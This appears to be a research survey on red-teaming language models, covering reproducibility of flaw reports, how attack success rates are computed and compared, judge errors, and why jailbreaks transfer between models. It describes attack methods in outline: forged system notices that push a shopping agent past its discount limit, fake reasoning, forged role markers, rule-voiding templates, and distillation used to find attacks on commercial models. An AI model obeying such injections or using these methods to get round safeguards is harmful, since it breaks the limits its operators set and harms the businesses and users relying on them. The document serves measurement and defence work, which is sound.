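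The analogy with software has limits. Most software flaws behave the same way every time under the same conditions, so one success confirms the report and one failure means that something in the set-up differs. A language model's output can vary under the same conditions, so one failure may be due to chance. A software engineer can also often trace a flaw to particular lines of code and check whether the attack reaches them, but nobody can identify a line of code that makes the shopping agent treat a forged notice as genuine. Old software can be hard to find, but anyone who has a copy can keep it, while an outside tester of a commercial model depends on the vendor to keep the old version running.

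### Flaw reports at DEF CON 2024

DEF CON's 2024 exercise borrowed from vulnerability reporting. The organisers asked for documented flaw reports, rather than one-off prompts, on a single open model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Over two days, 495 participants filed 200 reports. Participants had to argue that the model systematically violated its model card, the document describing what it was meant to do. The organisers based the report format on Inspect, a shared testing framework from the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), so that every report recorded inputs, outputs and settings in the same way.

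The system also logged every prompt and reply, including the failures. According to *To Err is AI*, this stopped participants from misleading the judges by submitting only the cases that worked. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

The judges rejected most reports at the first stage, usually because the reports showed a known kind of failure once without showing a pattern. To keep people interested, the judges introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks by the end of the first day. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges first turned down his single prompts, and again after this change. The $50 awards in between kept him going, and he went on to document broader failures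 and earned $2,350 in all.

The exercise also showed how a report can be wrong about its target without anyone knowing. OLMo ran behind a filter called WildGuard, and while processing reports the organisers discovered that the set-up was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard flagged a message, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, whereas a stricter set-up would have inserted a refusal itself. Participants could not see this. Someone who used the same model and filter in the stricter set-up might fail to reproduce their attacks, even with perfect transcripts.

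The judges assessed the evidence that participants submitted, which is closer to peer review than to reproduction. The exercise therefore supports the claim that hackers can learn to write better reports in a weekend, but it does not show how often other teams could reproduce the findings.

### Publishing attacks or withholding them

Anything that helps researchers reproduce an attack also helps people who want to misuse it. The Arena's organisers publicly released their testing software but only 95 of the successful attacks, compared with 2,679 in their full test set. All 95 had worked on Qwen, an open model, and none had transferred to any closed commercial model. This limits the harm, but outsiders can't use the released attacks to check the most striking results, such as the rerun rates on Claude and GPT models. On those models, they can only confirm that the released attacks still fail.

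The case for withholding an attack's text or code is strongest when the attack still works on widely used systems and its danger depends on the exact text. It is weaker when the paper describes the method in enough detail to rebuild it. The eight attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt without official code or human programming came within 4.5 points of their published rates on average. In such cases, withholding the code delays an attacker by less than an hour, although it may still make a real difference for a complicated method like GTA.

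One compromise is to share attacks with selected parties. The Arena's organisers gave AI companies the attacks on their own models and on open ones, and gave the full data to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. These recipients can check the results and work on defences, but their checks would not be fully independent, because staff from both institutes and several of the companies co-authored the paper. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. It proposes a standard report that the finder can send to several chosen recipients at once.

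Another compromise is a private test set. The Arena's organisers keep the full set of attacks secret but offer to run it on other people's models. A developer can then learn how a model scores without seeing the attacks, so it is harder to train the model to resist those particular texts. The developer still has to trust that the attacks are what the organisers describe and that the judging is sound. An independent auditor with access to the set could check both.

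### What a reproducible report contains

Asking for details in advance makes reports more complete. Dang and colleagues found that reports in a database with 29 required fields contained about 80 percent of the key components they looked for, compared with 23 percent in one that accepted any format. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix an AI flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, but most reporting forms have a set field only for the model's name.

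For the shopping agent, a report that would let the engineer test the technique might contain the following, with invented results.

| What to record | In the shopping-agent report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Messages that imitate a notice from the shop's system get the agent to exceed its 20 percent discount limit |
| Target system | Model and version, date, country, access through the shop's website, full system prompt, tools, filters, temperature |
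| Conversation | Every message, reply, tool call and tool result, in order |
| Tester's choices | What she wanted from each reply, and what she did when she didn't get it |
| Rule for success | The ordering tool receives a price below 80 percent of the list price |
| Search | 40 notices tried, of which 1 worked |
| Reruns | The successful notice worked in 7 of 10 fresh sessions |
| Control | The same request without a notice worked in 0 of 10 sessions |
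| Rebuild | A colleague who had not seen the notice wrote 20 from the description, of which 3 worked |

Testers can easily forget to report how they decided that an attack had succeeded. In the software databases that Dang and colleagues studied, fewer than 1 percent of reports included evidence of what a successful attack looks like. A price in a log is enough to show whether the attack on the shopping agent succeeded, but a tester who reports harmful advice needs to include the judge's instructions and some borderline examples.

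The reruns and the control support the claim about her particular notice. The rebuild supports the claim about the technique, because three successes in 20 show that someone else can make it work from a description, though not reliably. If the engineer writes five notices and all of them fail, his result is still compatible with hers, since at a 15 percent success rate all five would fail about 44 percent of the time.

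If the attack still works on other shops' agents, the tester can publish the table but give the transcript and the notice's exact wording only to the shop and the model's developer. Outside readers then can't rerun her prompt, but they can write their own notices and compare their success rates with her colleague's.

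## When attack success rates can be compared

Suppose a reader of the tester's published table writes 20 notices of his own and sends each one four times to a competitor's shopping agent. He counts a notice as a success if any of the four tries works, and 9 of the 20 succeed. The tester's colleague sent each of 20 notices once to the first shop's agent, and 3 succeeded. The success rate on the competitor's agent is three times as high, but the two agents may be equally vulnerable. If every notice has a 15 percent chance of working each time, four tries give it a 48 percent chance of working at least once.

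Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when such comparisons are sound. They treat a published rate as an estimate of a more general quantity. The results from the 20 notices, for example, are evidence about the probability that a newly written notice will get a forbidden sale. Chouldechova and colleagues call this probability α. Its value depends on the success criterion (what counts as misbehaviour), the distribution of goals (which forbidden things attackers ask for, and how often) and the test conditions, including the attacker's access, information and resources.

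Two attack success rates can be compared only if the quantities they measure are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

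### How attempts add up to a rate

Suppose the shop's tester tries each of four templates once on each of ten forbidden sales. The first template works for sales 1, 2 and 3, the second for 3 and 4, the third for 5, and the fourth for none. Six of her 40 attempts succeed, or 15 percent. Her best template works for three of the ten sales, or 30 percent. At least one template works for five of the ten, or 50 percent.

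Researchers report all three kinds of figure as attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often leave the calculation unclear, and the same label can refer to different calculations. One well-known paper uses "Top-1" for the success rate of the best single template, and another uses it for the share of goals that any attempt achieved.

The 30 percent probably overstates how well the template works, because the tester picked it after seeing its results on these ten sales. She would have to try it on new ones to find out how good it is. The figure also understates the shop's problem, since only other templates produced sales 4 and 5. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports this pattern for two families of automated attack. A developer who defended against only the best-scoring version of either attack could miss requests that other versions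 got through.

A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches automatically for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how the model picks its words and leaves the request unchanged. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

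Both figures are shares of goals, but Huang and colleagues gave one attack many more chances than the other. For GCG, they ran the search for 500 steps and then generated one response to each request. For their own method, they drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking of the 392, and the judge decided whether that one was a success. If a request has a 1 percent chance of getting a harmful response each time, it has a 98 percent chance of getting at least one in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore say that the two rates don't show which attack is better. GCG produces a candidate string at each of its 500 steps, so a fairer test would have tried 392 of those strings and counted a success if any of them worked.

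They also reran the experiment with 49 responses to each request under every setting, to see how much the settings themselves contributed. On the 13B model, a single response succeeded about 20 percent of the time under nearly all settings, and more often only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses increased with temperature.

This can happen because the same average success rate can come from different spreads of chances across requests. Suppose that at a low temperature, two requests in ten always succeed and eight never do. The success rate is then 20 percent whether each request gets one response or the best of 49. If a higher temperature gives all ten requests a 20 percent chance, the single-response rate is still 20 percent, but almost every request will succeed at least once in 49 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues measured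 a milder version of this change, in which many requests became less likely to succeed while others went from almost no chance to a small one.

Because repetition alone can raise the success rate so much, a jailbreak that gets many tries should beat a plain request that gets equally many. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this for a study by Chu and colleagues, which had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. That study gave each jailbreak about 50 tries at each request, but tried the plain requests, its baseline, only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline rate was 0.31 and the best jailbreak's was 0.88. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, the share that succeeded at least once was 0.83. Most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 0.6.

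The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so they don't show that repetition is nearly as good as the best jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues expected the two judges to agree on most responses, but results from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* cast doubt on this. That study repeated plain requests 100 times on the same model and used the same judge as Chouldechova and colleagues, a classifier built by Huang and colleagues. It reported a success rate of 80 percent with the classifier, 50 percent with a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were, and about 42 percent from an informal check by hand. The 0.83 may be inflated in the same way, especially as it was measured at a temperature of 2.0, which tends to produce less coherent text than the 0.8 used in the later study. Even so, a jailbreak's success rate over 50 tries is little evidence of how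 well the jailbreak works without the plain request's rate over 50 tries under the same judge.

The number of tries can also change which attack succeeds more often. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two automated attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that makes small random changes to the text succeeded less often than the other with one try per request, but more often with 15. This can happen when one attack has a small chance of success on many requests, while the other has a good chance on some and almost none on the rest.

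*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a larger reversal on the open model Vicuna. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64 percent success rate, compared with 32 percent for a science-fiction template. The researchers then gave the template five responses instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. The template's success rate rose to 66 percent, and the rewriting attack's fell to 16 percent. Cutting the searches also reduced the number of starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. The researchers recommend reporting success rates at several numbers of tries where possible.

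### Whether the goals match

Two campaigns can count attempts the same way and still pursue goals of very different difficulty. In Chu and colleagues' study, plain requests succeeded on the first try 31 percent of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52 percent of the time on Vicuna 7B. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests weren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that the relevant policies would not forbid on any reasonable reading, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

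They examined the ten requests about political activities because Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. They judged that one request clearly asked for something the policy prohibits, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Many only asked whether the model could do something, such as generate campaign materials, and a model can answer yes without producing any. The high success rates are therefore poor evidence that the models were breaking the policy.

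Attack success rates are difficult to compare across kinds of harm, even if every request is harmful. If a test's requests about crime are more blatant than its requests about adult content, a model may refuse more of them and appear safer on crime. Chouldechova and colleagues know of no principled way to match the difficulty of requests across kinds of harm. They accept the comparison if both sets of requests are sampled from what users actually ask, because the rates then show which kind of misbehaviour is more common in use.

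The mix of goals can also change during a manual campaign. If the shop pays testers for each success, they will learn which sales are easy to get and aim more of their attempts at those. The success rate by attempts then rises, even though the agent is no weaker. The rate by goals is less sensitive to this, but it depends on how many attempts each goal received.

### What judging errors do to a rate

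Even with the same goals and the same number of tries, two equally vulnerable systems can get different rates if the judge makes different mistakes on each. Suppose the judge assesses one response for each goal, and let α be the true share of successes. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it marks as successes. The rate to expect is then

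expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

The first term counts the successful attacks that the judge labels correctly, and the second counts the failed attacks that it mislabels as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate and the judge is equally accurate on both.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
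| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The formula gives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for system A and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for system B. System B looks less safe only because the judge is more likely to label its responses as successes. Checking the judge's accuracy on each system would not reveal this, because accuracy treats missed successes, which lower the measured success rate, the same as false alarms, which raise it.

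False positives distort the measured attack success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 percent, and a judge catches 90 percent of the successes but also counts 1 percent of the failures as successes. The measured rate will be about 1.4 percent on average, and more than two-thirds of the recorded successes will actually be failures.

Judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so for other models. In the same study, attacks on two other Claude models had success rates of 24 and 40 percent according to a rule-based judge, but 64 and 36 percent according to a language model.

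The errors can also depend on the attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attacks, one of which translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. This attack had the highest success rate of the eight (96 percent) when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and the lowest (2.7 percent) when a language model graded the content of the answers. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that in 31 the model had just translated the request back into English.

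Many researchers adopt a judge's criterion without stating it. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 5 developed their own definition of harm, while 23 used one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the judge model and 23 gave none. Some papers fell into more than one group.

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by giving the same responses to eight evaluators from those papers: a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers and four sets of grading instructions for GPT-4o. They collected the responses by attacking each of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with 520 harmful requests per attack method, using two methods. The first author also hand-labelled the 1,040 responses to one of the methods, GCG.

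According to the hand labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2 percent of the requests to Llama-2 and 5.0 percent of those to Llama-3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Six of the eight evaluators also produced success rates for the two models that were within one percentage point of each other. Of the other two, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark produced a lower success rate for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation service produced a lower one for Llama-2. If the hand labels are treated as correct, each evaluator's true and false positive rates on each model can be calculated from the error counts that Wan and colleagues report.

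| Evaluator and model | TPR | FPR | Measured rate | Hand-labelled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, Llama-2 | 17 of 22 (77%) | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| HarmBench classifier, Llama-3 | 10 of 26 (38%) | 0 of 494 (0%) | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation, Llama-2 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 11 of 498 (2.2%) | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation, Llama-3 | 6 of 26 (23%) | 34 of 494 (6.9%) | 7.7% | 5.0% |

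The HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look safer than it was by missing 16 of its 26 successes, 14 of which were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's service made Llama-3 look less safe by wrongly flagging 34 of its responses. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The service sees only the response and can react to the mention of a bomb, even in a refusal. Across the two models, 45 of the 58 successes it counted were false, even though its overall rate of 5.6 percent was close to the hand-labelled 4.6 percent, so a judge can get the rate about right when most of the successes it counts are wrong.

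The success rate also depends on the score an attack needs to count as a success. One set of grading instructions produced scores from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6 percent, and counting only 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3 percent.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge several limits. One person assigned the hand labels, so the team offers them as a reference point rather than as the truth. The experiment used English requests from a single dataset, two open models and two attacks, and GPT-4o was the grader for all four sets of instructions. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the gap between the models was statistically significant when measured with the moderation service but not with the HarmBench classifier. The review covers selected academic venues and may miss industry reports and preprints.

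Large differences depended less on the choice of evaluator. The second attack edits the model's internal workings to suppress refusals. Its measured success rate was higher than GCG's under all eight evaluators, by 58 to 91 percentage points.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) goes further, concluding from more than 6,000 human labels that judges do little better than chance on responses to attacks. But the researchers labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result probably understates how accurate judges are overall. The study also found that judging errors can change how attacks rank. On the small model Gemma-3-1B, best-of-N sampling went from the highest success rate to the lowest when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged responses that humans also considered harmful.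 This attack makes up to 10,000 tries at each request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless response by mistake. The correction does not account for successes that the judge missed.

A language model acting as judge may also give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked the judge for ten verdicts on each response and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict, though the test used only ten requests. They conclude that single verdicts inflate the rate, but requiring ten out of ten is also a stricter criterion. A response that the judge calls harmful 90 percent of the time would meet it only 35 percent of the time. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, the number of verdicts made no difference.

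Researchers who know a judge's error rates can correct for them. Rearranging the formula, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does, gives

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

which recovers the true rate of 0.5 for both systems in the example. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the error rates from a sample of human-labelled responses and adds a confidence interval for the corrected rate.

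The correction is unreliable if the judge can barely tell successes from failures. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, a 2-percentage-point error in the measured rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one labelled sample for several models assumes that the judge errs in the same way on all of them. The counts from Wan and colleagues show that this assumption can be badly wrong, so labelling a sample from each system is safer.

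### What two campaigns must share

A red team that only wants to show that a failure is possible can ignore all of this except the need for a correct judgement. Chouldechova and colleagues say their argument does not apply to all red teaming. They recognise that people often use it to show that a failure exists, or to find problems nobody had thought to look for, without trying to measure anything.

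The two Gray Swan competitions show why similar attack success rates may not mean similar vulnerability. Roughly 3.3 percent of attempts succeeded in the Agent Red Teaming challenge and 3.2 percent in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. But the Arena allowed only indirect, single-turn attacks, whereas the earlier challenge also allowed direct attacks and longer conversations. The models, scenarios and judging procedures also differed. The two rates therefore can't show whether agents became more or less robust between the competitions.

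Comparisons between models within the Arena are sounder, because the same scenarios and rules applied to all of them. Participants chose how to divide their effort between the models, and the judges may have made different errors on each, but these factors seem unlikely to explain the 17-fold difference in success rate between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Comparing the competitor's agent with the first shop's would require both campaigns to use the same written rule for success, such as the price check in the tester's report. They would also need to attempt the same forbidden sales, or samples from the same pool, make the same number of tries at each, and count them the same way. The attackers would need equal access, information and time. Skill also matters in manual testing, so ideally the same people would attack both agents in random order, without knowing which was which. If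 the judge were a language model instead of a price check, someone would also have to label a sample of each agent's responses to measure the judge's errors.

Even if the campaigns shared all of this, 20 notices each would be too few. If the agents were equally vulnerable, a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 9 would occur about 8 percent of the time. With 60 notices each, the same success rates would give 9 against 27, and a gap at least that large would occur less than 0.1 percent of the time.

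## Whether an attack found on one model works on others

The shop's tester has a forged notice that works in seven sessions out of ten, and she wonders whether to warn other shops. Some of them run agents on the same model as her shop, some on another model from the same developer, and some on a competitor's model. Her transcripts are direct evidence only about her own shop's agent, so to judge the risk to the others she needs to know how often attacks carry over from one model to another.

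### What a transfer rate measures

In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) say a prompt transfers between two models if a chosen judge counts both models' replies to it as harmful. The transfer rate for a set of attacks is the share of those successful on one model (the source) that also succeed, unchanged, on another (the target).

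Researchers don't always divide by the same total when they calculate the transfer rate. Cai and colleagues divide by all the harmful requests they tried, including those for which the attack failed on the source model. If a jailbreak method works on the source model for 20 of 50 requests, and all 20 prompts also work on the target model, the transfer rate is 100 percent as defined here and 40 percent by their formula.

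A transfer rate should also be compared with the source's own rerun rate. If 45 of 100 saved attacks succeed on the target, but only 50 succeed again on the source, the target is nearly as vulnerable to these attacks as the source, and its success rate is 90 percent of the source's (45 divided by 50). Most of the 55 failures on the target can then be explained without any difference between the models, since 50 attacks also fail when rerun on the source. The ratio can exceed 1 if the target is more vulnerable to these attacks than the source.

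A high transfer rate may only mean that the target model complies with almost any request. Cai and colleagues made jailbreaks for three fairly large models and tried them on six very small ones. Transfer was partial and varied with the small model and the jailbreak method. As a control, they used harmless prompts, which almost never produced an unsafe reply, but a model that complies with every harmful request would also pass that control. Sending the harmful requests without a jailbreak would show whether the jailbreaks made any difference.

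These rates apply only to unchanged text, but an attacker can adapt the attack to a new target. The tester's notice names her shop and its 20 percent limit. An agent at a shop with a different name and a 15 percent limit might reject the notice for those details alone, but accept it once they are corrected. The technique would then have transferred even though the original prompt did not.

In the Arena, the most successful strategy transferred slightly less well than three others. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and the one with the highest success rate (4.3 percent) was planting fake reasoning for the agent to mistake for its own. It ranked among the top three against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open models. When the organisers sent the saved attacks unchanged to every model, those using fake reasoning succeeded 27 percent of the time, compared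 with around 30 percent for the three other strategies. The organisers suspect that models expect reasoning in different formats, which an attacker could allow for by rewriting the text.

### What the two competitions found

In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues describe three patterns in how attacks from the 2025 challenge transferred between models. Attacks that broke the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones too, and those found on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred especially well. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had similar weaknesses. Some models, including o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were vulnerable to attacks found on almost any other model.

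The Arena's organisers tried each of their saved attacks once on each of the 13 models in the competition and two others. The results depended heavily on where an attack came from.

| Attacks that had broken | Number saved | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | 12–69% |
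| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 454 in total | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks found on Opus 4.5 worked on other models about as often as they did when rerun on Opus itself, or more often. Attacks found on Qwen succeeded at a similar rate when rerun on Qwen, but hardly any worked on the two most robust models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit a more fundamental weakness to get past strong safety training, while simpler tricks work only on weak models.

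The figures for Opus are imprecise because they are based on only 44 attacks. A measured rate of 44 percent is compatible with a true rate of roughly 30 to 59 percent, and 81 percent with roughly 67 to 90. These ranges assume that the attacks are independent, and would be wider if several came from one person reusing one idea. The rate of zero for Qwen's attacks is more precise, because with 276 attacks a true rate above 2 percent is very unlikely.

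Differences in the scenarios covered may explain part of the contrast. Participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, so its saved attacks come mostly from the scenarios in which it was weakest, and other models may also be weak in those. Because each scenario contributed at most nine attacks, Qwen's 276 attacks must cover at least 31 scenarios, including many in which nobody broke Opus. A fairer test would compare attacks found on the two models within the same scenarios.

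The 2025 challenge doesn't have this problem, because its organisers saved nearly the same number of attacks for each pairing of model and behaviour. But its replayed conversations can include the old model's concessions, which probably raise the transfer rate. The Arena avoids this second problem. Since the two datasets have different flaws and show the same asymmetry, the asymmetry is probably real.

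The average success rate of all the saved attacks on a model is harder to interpret, because it includes attacks first found on that model and depends on how many attacks came from each model. It ranged from 53 percent on Qwen3 VL to 2.5 percent on Opus, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 45 percent. On Opus, 2.5 percent is about 67 successes, and at least 22 of those were reruns of attacks that had broken it before, so attacks from other models succeeded less than 2 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 344 of the attacks and Opus 44, and a set with equal numbers from each model would have contained more of the attacks that transfer well.

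Differences in attack strength and model robustness could explain much of the asymmetry. If these were the only differences that mattered, strong attacks would work on nearly every model and weak ones only on the less robust models, so breaking the most robust model would be good evidence that an attack was strong. But this wouldn't explain why models from the same developer are vulnerable to similar attacks.

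Studies of automated jailbreaks point the same way, although their methods differ too much for the results to be pooled. *ICON* (2026) reports that its multi-turn prompts that worked on Claude 4.5 also worked on GPT-4o 95.9 percent of the time and on Llama 4 92.3 percent of the time. *JailBound* (2026) built its attacks on Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model. These attacks succeeded 43.9 percent of the time on a small Gemma model, 29.5 percent on GPT-4.1 and 20.8 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one pair of models in both directions and found that prompts made for OpenAI's o4-mini transferred to Qwen2.5-Max better than the reverse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of published methods, found that the best one had an average transfer rate of about 43 percent. That average depends on the models in the survey as much as on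 the method, and adding a few robust models would lower it.

### Attacks that work almost everywhere

An attack transfers if it also works on other models, and it is universal if it also works for other harmful requests. An attack can have either property without the other. The organisers of both competitions looked for attacks that were universal and transferred.

The researchers used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar wording and meaning get similar lists. They then linked successful attacks whose similarity exceeded a threshold (0.9 out of 1 in the 2025 challenge, 0.8 in the Arena) and treated each connected group as a cluster. In the Arena, five clusters counted as universal because they spanned at least three scenarios.

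| Cluster | Scenarios | Models | Attacks | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment with a fake control panel | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| Formal document that declares the old rules void | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Visually formatted list of overriding rules | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Invented "alignment modes" | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Harmless opening followed by commands | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

Dziemian and colleagues take the spread of the largest cluster as a sign that the major models share a weakness, possibly in how developers train them to follow instructions.

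Nine models and 21 scenarios can be paired in 189 ways, and 63 attacks can account for at most a third of those pairs, so the spread doesn't mean that one text breaks all nine models in all 21 scenarios. The clusters also contain only successes, so they don't show how often the templates failed. Together they hold 117 attacks, about 4 percent of those saved, and Zou and colleagues likewise say that most attacks in the 2025 challenge were closely tailored to one behaviour and one model.

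One template from the 2025 challenge has a slot for the harmful task and needs only a single message. It worked for 58 percent of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50 percent on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33 percent on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. Because these rates count failures as well as successes, they are better evidence of universality than the number of models a cluster spans, though none of these five models is among the most resistant.

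Four of the Arena's five clusters each came from a single person. A red team without one of those people might have missed that person's template and reported fewer universal attacks on the same models. Nine people contributed to the fifth cluster, but the organisers caution that participants may have converged on similar templates because they already knew the same techniques.

### Attack strength and similarity between models

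Angell and colleagues offer the most developed explanation of why attacks transfer. They argue that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents its input, so it should also work on models that represent input similarly. They predict that the stronger an attack is on the original model, and the more alike the two models are, the more likely it is to transfer.

Strength is the average score of ten replies from the source. To measure similarity, the researchers gave each of their 20 open models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the model's internal activity (a long list of numbers) at the end of each prompt, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that produced the most similar activity in that model, its nearest neighbours. Two models are alike to the extent that they agree on which prompts are neighbours:

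similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either.

If two models share 60 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt, each has 40 that the other lacks, so the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Values above 0.5 were rare. The prompts are harmless, so the measure should not depend on what the models refuse.

The researchers then tested how well an attack's strength on one model (the source) predicts whether at least one of ten replies from another (the target) will count as a success. They measured this with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Predictions were never poor for very similar models, while those for dissimilar models varied and were sometimes good. The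 relationship between similarity and prediction quality was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which leaves 15 distinct pairs.

The AUROC measures how well an attack's strength on the source model predicts whether it works on the target, not how often attacks transfer. If 95 percent of all attacks succeed on a target, the transfer rate is high from any source, even if strength on the source doesn't help predict which few attacks fail.

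Similar models also tend to share a developer, training data and methods, any of which might be the real cause. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly by distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the replies of another (the teacher). They did this for three pairs of models from different families, such as a Qwen student with a larger Gemma teacher. The student was trained on the teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with 5,120 of the student's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

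In the Gemma and Qwen pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student after distillation worked better on the teacher than those that were strong on the student before distillation. The same was true in the other two pairs. The researchers also used an automated method to build new attacks on each student, and the attacks built after distillation transferred better than those built before.

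Distillation made the student a better guide to which jailbreaks work on the teacher. It didn't make existing jailbreaks more effective against the teacher, which never changed. An attacker could collect a commercial model's answers to innocent questions, train an open model on them, and use that copy to find attacks on the commercial model.

The experiment supports similarity as a cause of transfer, but the students' extra training on refusals could also explain some of the result. If that training made the students harder to break, the attacks that still worked on them would be stronger on average, and stronger attacks transfer better regardless of similarity. Training a student on the same refusals together with its own harmless replies would help separate the two effects. The evidence is also limited to three pairs of open text models, one round of training for each, and one kind of newly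 built attack.

### Other explanations

Shared training is the most obvious alternative explanation. It is partly compatible with Angell and colleagues' account, since models that learn from similar data may end up with similar representations. If developers' refusal training has gaps in the same places, more varied training could close them, but Angell and colleagues think the flaw is deeper and recommend separate filters outside the model. An older version of the idea comes from research on image classifiers. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that different classifiers tend to learn the same fragile features, so the same small change to an image makes them all misclassify it.

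Attacks may also transfer because models use similar formats. Language models receive a conversation as one long text, with markers showing which parts are the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own replies. An attacker who forges these markers can pass off an injection as an instruction from the developer. Where models use similar markers, or were trained on text containing each other's markers, one forgery may work on many of them. Forged system instructions were among the most common strategies in the 2025 challenge, and variants of them broke every model. In the Arena, forged markers and forged conversation history were two of the three strategies that transferred best. However, many of these attacks also use other tricks, and nobody has tested how often they succeed without the forged markers.

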